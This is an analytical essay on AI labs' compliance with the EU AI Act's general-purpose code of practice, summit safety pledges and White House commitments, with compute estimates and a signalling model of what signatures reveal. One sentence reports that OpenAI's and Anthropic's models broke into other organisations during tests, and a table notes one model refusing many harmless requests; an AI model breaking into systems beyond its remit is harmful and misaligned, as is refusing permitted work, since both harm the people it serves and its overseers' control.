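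Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes it as the lab's first AI model. A smaller version, described in *Inkling-Small Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), followed on 30 July. Both models have the Apache 2.0 licence.

In its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ticked "No" for the template's question about whether the provider has signed the code. It left the comment space for that question empty and gave 15 July as the date of release on the EU market. The lab's own answer is better evidence than a missing name on the Commission's list, where some signatories may not appear immediately.

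#### Whether Inkling poses a systemic risk under the Act

Inkling qualifies for the open-source exemption only if it is not a systemic-risk model, and it may well be one. It has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active per token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Raschka reports that it was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

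This puts Inkling roughly a tenth over the threshold, which is less than the likely error in such a rough estimate.

Later training also counts towards the total, because the European Commission's guidelines (2025) refer to the cumulative computation used for training. Raschka reports that the lab collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. If these averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them and training on them would add only about 1 per cent. Inkling is therefore probably just over the threshold, though only the lab has the exact figure.

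If Inkling's training compute is over the threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and Thinking Machines would have had to notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55. No public document shows whether it did. The lab could also have made a decent case that Inkling isn't dangerous enough to be classed as a model with systemic risk. According to the model card, Inkling solves 63.8 per cent of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 89.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab also said that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

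The lab's argument for its main safety conclusion is weaker. It found that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already provide. This compares Inkling with other labs' models, which may themselves be unsafe. In the same month, the AI Office told signatories they should rely on that kind of reasoning only in exceptional circumstances.

Smaller models from the same lab can fall below the threshold. Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters, so it would reach only about a third of the threshold even if it were trained on all 45 trillion tokens.

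#### What the lab has published without signing

The lab appointed EDPO, a company that represents foreign firms in the EU, as its authorised representative. A lab relying on the open-source exemption wouldn't have needed one. This lab may have concluded that Inkling was over the threshold, or it may have appointed one as a precaution.

It also published its training summary on the official template on the day of release. By the middle of 2026, neither Mistral, which signed the full code, nor xAI, which signed part of it, had done this for its own models, though the duty applies to all three labs.

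The summary gives little detail. The lab names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It confirms that it used crawlers but doesn't identify them. It lists only broad types of content, such as academic and code-related material, where the template calls for the most relevant domain names.

The template also includes a question about which models on the market, if any, produced synthetic training data. The American lab wrote in its EU summary that it used internal and third-party models, but it did not name them. According to Raschka, the lab's fine-tuning began with data from other labs' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

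The lab says its policy requires crawlers and data partners to respect robots.txt and not bypass passwords or other access controls. This is close to two rules in the code's copyright chapter, so those rules probably aren't why the lab didn't sign.

Thinking Machines' safety testing also overlaps with the code. The model card covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, the four risk areas that the code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess, although the manipulation tests looked at everyday conversations rather than effects on whole populations. For weapons and cyberattacks, the lab used outside testers and versions of the model with refusals suppressed. But it gives its conclusions on dangerous capabilities without the underlying scores, so readers can't check them.

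### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Reflection in 2024, according to the profile accompanying Chowdhery's *RL for Autonomous Coding*. Its first product, a coding assistant called Asimov, ran on other companies' models at launch.

Reflection released its first open model, Beam, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), five weeks after the September copy of the Commission's list. Reflection's absence from that copy is therefore no evidence of whether it chose to sign once it had a model to place on the market. It may have signed since.

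Beam is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and has 23.4 billion active parameters out of 501.3 billion, according to Turing Post. Reflection doesn't appear to have published the number of training tokens. Pre-training alone would have reached the threshold at about 71 trillion tokens, and the 45 trillion used for Inkling would have taken Beam less than two thirds of the way. Reflection also used intensive reinforcement learning, which could add a lot of compute, but Beam is more likely below the threshold than above it. If so, the open-source exemption applies, and Reflection needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. No training summary for Beam seems to be public.

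Reflection's next model could be different. Turing Post lists agreements for computing power worth up to $6.3 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI, and more than $1 billion with Nebius, a cloud company. Reflection's investors valued it at $25 billion before their latest investment, so if it has to show compliance without the code, it can't claim to lack the money, as a small start-up might.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

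DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were both founded in 2023, and both publish weights that European companies can run on their own servers. A company that does this can keep its users' data away from China, but it still lacks any details about the model's training that the developer has not disclosed. If the open-source exemption applies, the European company has no right to ask for documentation.

The exemption probably covers at least their older models. DeepSeek released R1, its best-known model, under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. This requirement is closer to a demand for credit than a restriction on use, so it may not disqualify the model.

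Those models were also well below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The figure for Kimi K2 is about 3 × 10^24. R1 and Kimi K2 were available before 2 August 2025, so they are what Clifford Chance (2025) calls legacy models, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

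DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were released later, so the extra time doesn't apply to them. They may also be closer to the threshold. If either model exceeds it, its developer must have an authorised representative in the EU and meet all the Article 55 duties, even if it releases the weights openly.

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's missing training summaries are more revealing than their missing signatures, because the summaries are compulsory and the code is optional. For an open-source lab below the threshold, the code also adds little beyond the copyright chapter. The AI Accountability Lab found no summary from either company, but it did find one from MiniMax, which is also Chinese, so being in China does not prevent a lab from publishing one. DeepSeek and Moonshot have probably paid little attention to the Act as a whole, although they may have dealt with the AI Office in private.

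The lack of a signature does not show that these labs' models are less safe than those of signatories. In its model card for Inkling, Thinking Machines compares several models on FORTRESS, a test that includes hostile requests related to national security and public safety. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Developer's position on the code | Score on hostile requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Full signatory | 96.0% |
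| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full signatory | 82.4% |
| Inkling | Not a signatory | 78.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not listed | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full signatory | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not listed | 36.0% |

Moonshot's model did as well as Google's. DeepSeek's did much worse than either, but all six models scored between 98 and 100 per cent on StrongREJECT, a second test of harmful requests. Fable 5's lead came with a much lower score on harmless requests, 55.1 per cent, while the others scored at least 95. For the three open models, these scores apply only to the version that the developer released.

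### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) quotes Meta's claim that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

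The complaint that the code goes further than the law has some merit. Article 55, for example, requires providers to evaluate their models, but it doesn't mention the independent outside evaluators that the safety chapter normally requires. The code is voluntary, though, and Meta could still show compliance in another way.

Google had a similar worry but chose to sign. The same Euronews article quotes a Google executive who, in a post announcing the decision, said that the Act and the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI. The objection therefore can't fully explain why Meta didn't sign.

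Refusing to sign probably put labs at a disadvantage, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's decision not to sign shows that an American company could refuse, at least if it had a large legal team.

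Meta is also releasing open-weight models again. Marshall reports that Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open the day before Reflection released Beam, and that Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. If Muse Spark Open is a systemic-risk model, Meta has to meet the Article 55 duties without relying on the code.

### The separate code on labelling

A year after refusing to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Meta signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which explains how to meet the AI Act's rules on marking and labelling. The European Commission (2026) listed Meta as a signatory in July 2026, and the rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026), the code has one section mainly for providers of generative AI systems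 and another for deployers, the organisations that use them.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section. The full list gives this picture of the companies discussed here:

- Meta and Mistral signed the section for providers.
- Black Forest Labs and Dweve, a possible newer lab, signed both sections.
- xAI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, SSI, DeepSeek and Moonshot signed neither.
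- Amazon and IBM signed neither, although both are full signatories of the general-purpose code.

Meta's two decisions suggest that it objects to particular demands and not to EU codes in general. Marking an image as AI-generated reveals nothing about training data and requires no report on systemic risks. Shared ways of marking such images are also useful to Meta because it runs social networks. But timing could also explain the difference, since Meta refused the first code a year before the Commission could fine model providers and signed the second shortly before the labelling rules were due to take effect.

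xAI made the opposite choice, signing the chapter on the gravest risks but not the code on marking images. Grok generates pictures, so xAI has to show by other means that it marks them properly. Its absence doesn't prove that it fails to do so, and Amazon's and IBM's absence is a reason not to read hostility into it.

The labelling list is even less informative about the remaining newer labs. The legal duty falls on providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not on those that supply only a model. SSI has no product, and Inkling and Beam are text-generating models that other firms can build into their own products. DeepSeek and Moonshot do run chatbots, so the question of compliance does arise for them, but neither seems to have addressed it publicly.

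The table gives each company's status on the September list, updated where the company itself has said more.

| Lab | Founded | Own model on the EU market | Status under the general-purpose code | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None known | Not listed | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Inkling, since 15 July 2026 | Not a signatory, by its own account | Unknown |
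| Reflection AI | 2024 | Beam, since 16 October 2026 | Not listed before Beam's release; unknown since | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Open-weight models, including V4 Pro | Not listed | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 | Not listed | Unknown |
| Meta (for comparison) | 2004 | Several, including the Llama models | Refused in July 2025 | Legal uncertainty, demands beyond the Act, harm to innovation |

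## The same labs' summit pledges and how they were kept

xAI and Mistral had made a safety promise to governments more than a year before the EU published its code. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list ran from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to Samsung, G42 of Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

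Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025): the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Because 01.AI was founded in 2023, three of the 20 signatories are newer labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Black Forest Labs, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI are not among the 20. Some of these labs did not exist in May 2024, but the late additions show that a company could join afterwards.

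### What the companies promised

The central promise had a date attached. Each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes on to describe what each company would do:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them
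- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- lay down what it would do if a model reached one, which in the extreme meant not developing or deploying the model at all.

It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the text doesn't specify by whom. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. If a company changes its approach, it has to say so publicly and give its reasons.

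Much of what the labs pledged at the summit reappears in the EU code's safety chapter. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who was advising xAI when it signed the pledges, predicted in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

| | Seoul commitments | EU safety chapter |
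|---|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if risks can't be kept below them | Write a Framework with measurable risk tiers, give it to the AI Office, and proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release |
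| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | None for breaking the chapter itself, but the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |

The Seoul text is stricter than the EU code about publication. It requires a public framework, whereas the code's safety chapter requires signatories to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk. A lab that shares its framework only with the EU could therefore comply with the code and still breach its Seoul pledge.

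The governments attached no consequence to missing the deadline, and the Paris summit didn't add one. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that the summit ignored the Seoul promises altogether. Both are opinion pieces by people who wanted more attention to safety, but they agree that the summit didn't follow up on the promises. A company that failed to deliver a framework faced only bad publicity from a few nonprofits.

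### How many companies published a framework

The answer depends on what counts as keeping the pledge.

| Date | What counts | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Met every part of the pledge in public | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| 19 February 2025 | Published something, including a draft | Probably 10 of 16 | 63% |
| March 2025 | Published something, including a draft | 12 of 20 | 60% |
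| December 2025 | Published a framework | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| December 2025 | Framework has thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, made the strictest early count when it graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of them, including xAI, Mistral and Meta, had missed at least one part of the pledge. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Those six were probably the original signatories that METR later counted as having no framework for severe risks. If so, the other ten had published something within days of the summit.

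METR's own count records only whether each company has a framework. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that did, and the number was still twelve in December. By then METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework of any kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Including them would bring the total to 14 of 20.

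The deadline seems to have had an effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Since all twelve existed by the end of March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of the year, around the time of the Paris summit. Companies then stopped publishing them, and those that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to publish late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but most of the eight companies without one were based elsewhere.

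The last row of the table is based on three of the elements METR looked for in the twelve documents. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, as the Seoul text asks. Even this count is generous, because METR recorded whether a framework covers a subject, not how well.

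A more demanding test produced much lower marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

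The low scores partly reflect a hard benchmark, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. Some of the detailed findings are harder to excuse. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is central to the Seoul pledge. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, without making clear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. The researchers scored the companies' documents, so a lab's actual practice could be better or worse.

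The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. The promise to stop in the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. All four companies were among the six with the most complete frameworks, so the share that still meets the Seoul pledge in full may now be below 30 per cent.

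### xAI's draft and the date it missed

xAI had something to show in February 2025, but it was a draft. It applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, which left out Grok 3, released the same month. xAI promised a final version within three months.

xAI had not published a final framework when the three months ran out in May. It did so on 20 August, nearly three weeks after announcing that it would sign the EU's safety chapter. The framework took six months instead of three and came half a year after the Seoul deadline.

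The August document does not clearly support the view that the law succeeded where a voluntary promise had failed, although the order of events fits it. xAI did not mention the EU code in the document and left out thresholds for several risks that the safety chapter requires signatories to cover. A lab writing mainly to satisfy the chapter would presumably have included them. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and xAI had another reason to publish because it was being criticized publicly for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. The signature and the framework may also both have resulted from something else, such as a decision that summer to get the company's safety paperwork in order before the Act applied.

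The next two versions are better evidence that xAI responds to law, because in both xAI named the rules it was following. It wrote the 30 December 2025 version for California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. In the 30 June 2026 version, dated a month before the Commission gained its power to fine, it credited the code's safety chapter. Timing alone would prove little, because with three legal dates in a year, most weeks are close to one of them.

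The Seoul pledge also deserves some credit, because without the summit deadline xAI might not have written a draft, and it would have had less to build on in August. My best guess is that the pledge started the work, the law kept it going, and both contributed to the August version.

xAI's August framework partly met the Seoul commitments. METR found that it included thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but no conditions for halting development and no commitment on how often to test. Counting xAI's two numerical limits as capability thresholds is generous, since neither measured a dangerous capability.

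xAI's June 2026 version dropped the numerical limits, which brought it closer to the EU chapter but further from the Seoul commitments. The chapter lets xAI include its risk tiers only in the copy it gives the AI Office. In Seoul, xAI promised to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its commitments, which include setting thresholds, but it no longer tells the public what its thresholds are. xAI could invoke the exception for sensitive information, though it had published limits for ten months without apparent harm.

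### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral signed the summit pledge on the same day as xAI and has published no framework. It had none for the Paris summit or when METR made its list in December 2025. Mistral signed the EU code after making the pledge, but the Future of Life Institute still found no framework in June 2026, more than two years after the pledge.

Each company promised in Seoul to publish a framework by a fixed date, whether or not it had a frontier model by then. That weakens Mistral's best defence, which is that the commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and that its models arguably did not in early 2025. Cohere, Naver and G42 were no closer to the frontier, and all three published frameworks. Magic, a much less well-known start-up, also published one, so a shortage of staff isn't much of an excuse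 either.

The defence has also weakened over time. When Mistral launched Large 4 in October 2026, it wrote that the model "pushes the frontier of open-weight performance" and claimed that it beat any open-weight model from the US or Europe by a wide margin. These statements make it hard for Mistral to argue that a pledge about frontier models doesn't apply to it.

Mistral may have written a Framework for the AI Office, as the safety chapter would require if Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. If so, the EU code led Mistral to write a private framework, when the summit pledge had not led it to publish one. It would also be harder to explain why Mistral hasn't published an edited version, since it could do so easily. If there is no Framework, Mistral may be in breach of both promises. Outsiders can't tell whether the document exists.

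According to the institute's index, Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey or submit a report to the G7's reporting scheme, under which AI developers publish answers to a standard questionnaire about their safety practices. xAI did neither, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did both.

Lack of interest is one possible explanation. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier AI. According to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down. A company can criticise careless rivals and still take safety seriously, but Mistral had promised a safety framework and not produced one, which leaves it open to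 the same charge.

01.AI is also on METR's list of companies that had published nothing, so none of the three newer labs that signed in Seoul delivered a final framework on time, and only xAI has delivered one since. The older signatories did better, and 11 of the 17 had published by March 2025. Three labs are too few to generalize about young companies, and each had its own circumstances. For instance, 01.AI joined three days before the deadline.

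### Evidence from the White House pledges

An earlier set of promises gives a larger sample. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had done about their commitments by the end of 2024.

Neither xAI nor Mistral signed those commitments, but both agreed to the Seoul text, which has a paragraph of "current best practices" covering the same eight subjects, from testing models with simulated attacks to protecting their weights. The study's results are relevant to both labs because they made much the same promises as the companies it examined.

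The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the company itself had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent, and settled the others with the rest of the team. They had disagreed partly because some companies published much more detail than others, and partly because some commitments were vaguely worded. It was unclear, for example, exactly what a company must do to "advance privacy".

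| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13. The 92 per cent average for labelling is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

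Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Their scores for individual companies average 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measures how much of the pledge an outsider could confirm, which was about half. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The study also can't show how much of the confirmed half the companies would have done without the pledge. For example, all of them reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising.

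Companies did worst on promises that were demanding or hard for outsiders to check. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that gave an American safety institute access to their models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The later signatories, most of them smaller, thus showed much less evidence of keeping their promises, as the newer labs roughly did after Seoul. However, none of the 16 companies was founded in 2023 or later, so the comparison is only suggestive.

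Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges as much as the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges, and two years later the public still could not tell what most signatories had done. The researchers recommend precise wording, promises that fit each company's business, and a public progress report after, say, six months. The Seoul commitments had already done some of this by specifying a document and a deadline. We can therefore tell that Mistral missed the deadline, but assessing its record on most of the eight best practices would take a separate study.

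### New Delhi and the Paris Call

The 2026 pledges contain less that anyone could check. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, companies voluntarily committed to share aggregated, anonymous data on how people use AI and to test models better across languages and cultures. Both commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages get little attention from American labs. Neither requires a safety framework or a risk threshold, so a lab could keep both without doing anything about the dangers discussed in Seoul.

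The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French presidency published on 9 November 2026, returns to safety. Its signatories declare a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that six countries and ten companies had signed. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. It is unconfirmed whether xAI or Mistral signed either the New Delhi commitments or the Paris Call.

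Under the Call, companies are to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn each other about serious incidents. Such warnings could be valuable after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests. Signatories of the EU's safety chapter must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the chapter doesn't require them to tell their competitors.

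The Paris Call sets no deadline and no common limit on risk. Mistral's failure after Seoul was easy to establish because the company had promised a specific document by a specific date. A company that signed the Call and then allowed no outside testing could say that testing had not been appropriate.

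## Does signing under legal pressure reveal more than a summit pledge?

Outsiders can predict what a lab will do somewhat better from its signature on the EU code than from a summit pledge, but they learn little more about why. If a lab signs because its lawyers fear the AI Office, and commissions outside tests for the same reason, outsiders could correctly expect the tests from its signature without knowing the lab's motive.

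A lab's reasons for testing its models properly don't matter to a bank that just wants well-tested models next year. They do matter to someone who wants to know how the lab would treat a dangerous model if the EU relaxed its rules, because the legal pressure to behave well would be gone.

### Why an easy promise tells so little

The standard account of what an act like signing reveals comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are.

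In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied that long would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer can tell the two groups apart, even if the workers learn nothing useful.

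If the requirement were half a unit of education, everyone would study, and the employer couldn't use education to tell applicants apart. However hard an act is, it separates two types only if it is harder for one than for the other.

A summit pledge takes about the same effort from careful and careless labs, since both have to approve a text and send someone to the announcement. Signing the EU's safety chapter could require more work from a careless lab, which would have to hire people and delay releases, than from a lab that already tests its models thoroughly. But the careless lab would do that extra work only if it expected to have to keep its promise. Much of the disagreement about the code is over how likely labs are to have to keep their promises.

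Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI labs badly. He assumes that employers eventually learn how good their workers are and correct their mistaken beliefs, but the public seldom learns how carefully a lab assessed a model. He also assumes that workers look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Labs make promises every few months, so breaking one could make people doubt the next. Even a summit pledge therefore carries some weight, provided that someone tracks whether labs keep their promises.

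### Four acts in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a careful lab would take the action divided by the probability that a careless lab would. A lab counts as careful here if it would spend money or delay a release to limit severe risks even if no law required it, and as careless if it would not.

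Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab is careful. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Act | Probability from a careful lab | Probability from a careless lab | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the lab is careful, after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledge | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Full signature of the EU code | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 56% |
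| Signature of the safety chapter only | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Open refusal of the code | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |

The last three rows are the options for a lab that has a systemic-risk model and must choose one of them, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent for each type. Real labs can also stay silent, as several have.

The pledge and the full signature barely change the estimate, because most labs, careful or careless, would give both. A refusal changes it a lot, but only because the example assumes that careless labs refuse three times as often as careful ones. Meta gave legal reasons for refusing. If a quarter of careful labs would refuse for such reasons, the ratio rises to 0.83 and the chance that a refuser is careful is 45 per cent, close to the observer's starting estimate.

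The figure for the safety-only signature is the least stable. If careless labs chose it 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the ratio would fall to 0.75 and the estimate to 43 per cent, so the signature would count slightly against the lab. Its meaning depends on why a careless lab might want that chapter alone, which can't be determined from the numbers.

A lab's conduct can easily outweigh its signatures. A lab that made the summit pledge and signed the full code has a combined ratio of about 1.4, or a 58 per cent chance of being careful. If we assume that 20 per cent of careful labs and 60 per cent of careless ones would leave a promised safety framework unpublished for two years, the estimate for a lab that does so drops to 32 per cent. Mistral's public record follows this pattern, but the percentages aren't estimates for Mistral.

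Multiplying the ratios assumes that the acts are independent once we know the lab's type, which they probably aren't. If a lab signs most things it is asked to sign, each signature adds little new evidence, so 1.4 is too high.

The same example can be used to predict conduct. Suppose careful labs commission outside tests 90 per cent of the time whatever the rules. Careless labs do so 20 per cent of the time if left alone, and 60 per cent of the time if they have signed the code and the AI Office is monitoring them. If labs are equally likely to be careful or careless and there are no rules, an observer would expect 55 per cent of them to commission tests. A full signature raises that figure to 59 per cent because it is evidence that a lab is careful. Including the effect of the AI Office's monitoring raises it to 77 per cent.

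However, the AI Act also binds labs that don't sign. If the Act alone led careless labs to test 50 per cent of the time, it would account for 30 of the 40 percentage points of improvement, and signing would account for only 10.

### How pressure weakens the signature

The main reason to discount a signature made under legal pressure is that careless labs sign too. Signing makes compliance easier and a lab can withdraw without penalty, so even a lab indifferent to safety could easily decide to sign. If every lab signed, a signature would provide no evidence about whether a lab cares about safety.

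Signing could appeal more to careless labs than to careful ones. The European Commission tells signatories they will benefit from "increased trust" from the Commission and others. That trust is worth most to a lab that would look bad under close inspection, since a careful lab could show good work without signing. If this effect were strong enough, it would reverse the condition in Spence's model, and a signature would be evidence of carelessness.

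Signatures can also hide differences that used to be visible. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry. Without a shared standard, companies respond to public criticism in different ways, which outsiders can learn from. Once they all adopt one standard, the good and bad performers look alike. The Commission's list has this effect to some extent, because it names both Anthropic and Mistral as signatories although their public records on safety are very different.

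### How pressure strengthens it

The argument that signing the EU code reveals more starts with its more specific text. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a White House pledge in September 2026 calling for "robust internal controls" and independent audits. A company could claim almost any controls were robust. The EU code's safety chapter divides responsibility for risk into four roles and requires signatories to describe in their Frameworks who holds each one, so an official at the AI Office can see if a role is missing.

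EU authorities can also punish some failures. President Trump called the White House pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, where the same companies face fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. A lab that ignores the safety chapter risks this fine if doing so also breaks the Act.

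Whether this changes how careless labs behave depends on how likely they think a fine is. A lab with €1 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €30 million. If skipping outside tests saves it €5 million, the maximum fine outweighs the saving only if the lab thinks its chance of paying it is above one in six. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the fining powers began. That is small compared with a leading lab, but the chapter's drafters expected at most 15 providers of systemic-risk models, which would mean more than two officials for each. A careless lab could hope to get away with weak tests, but probably not with having no Framework at all.

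Refusing to sign the code puts a lab at a disadvantage, which is a reason to take refusals, rather than signatures, more seriously. A lab that turns down the easy route must object strongly to something in the code or be confident that it can manage without it. The greater the disadvantage, the more labs sign for convenience and the less each signature reveals about motives. A lab's absence from a summit pledge reveals little, because staying out has so few consequences that the lab may have done so just because nobody invited it.

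A signature given under threat of fines predicts a lab's conduct better than one given freely, but it is weaker evidence of the lab's motives and may reveal no more about them than a summit pledge does. The EU code does have the advantage that someone can check whether the signatory did what it promised.

### What a choice of chapters can reveal

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House pledge. Before that, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the EU code in full, xAI had signed only one chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Responses to the code therefore show a difference between Meta and Anthropic that the pledge does not.

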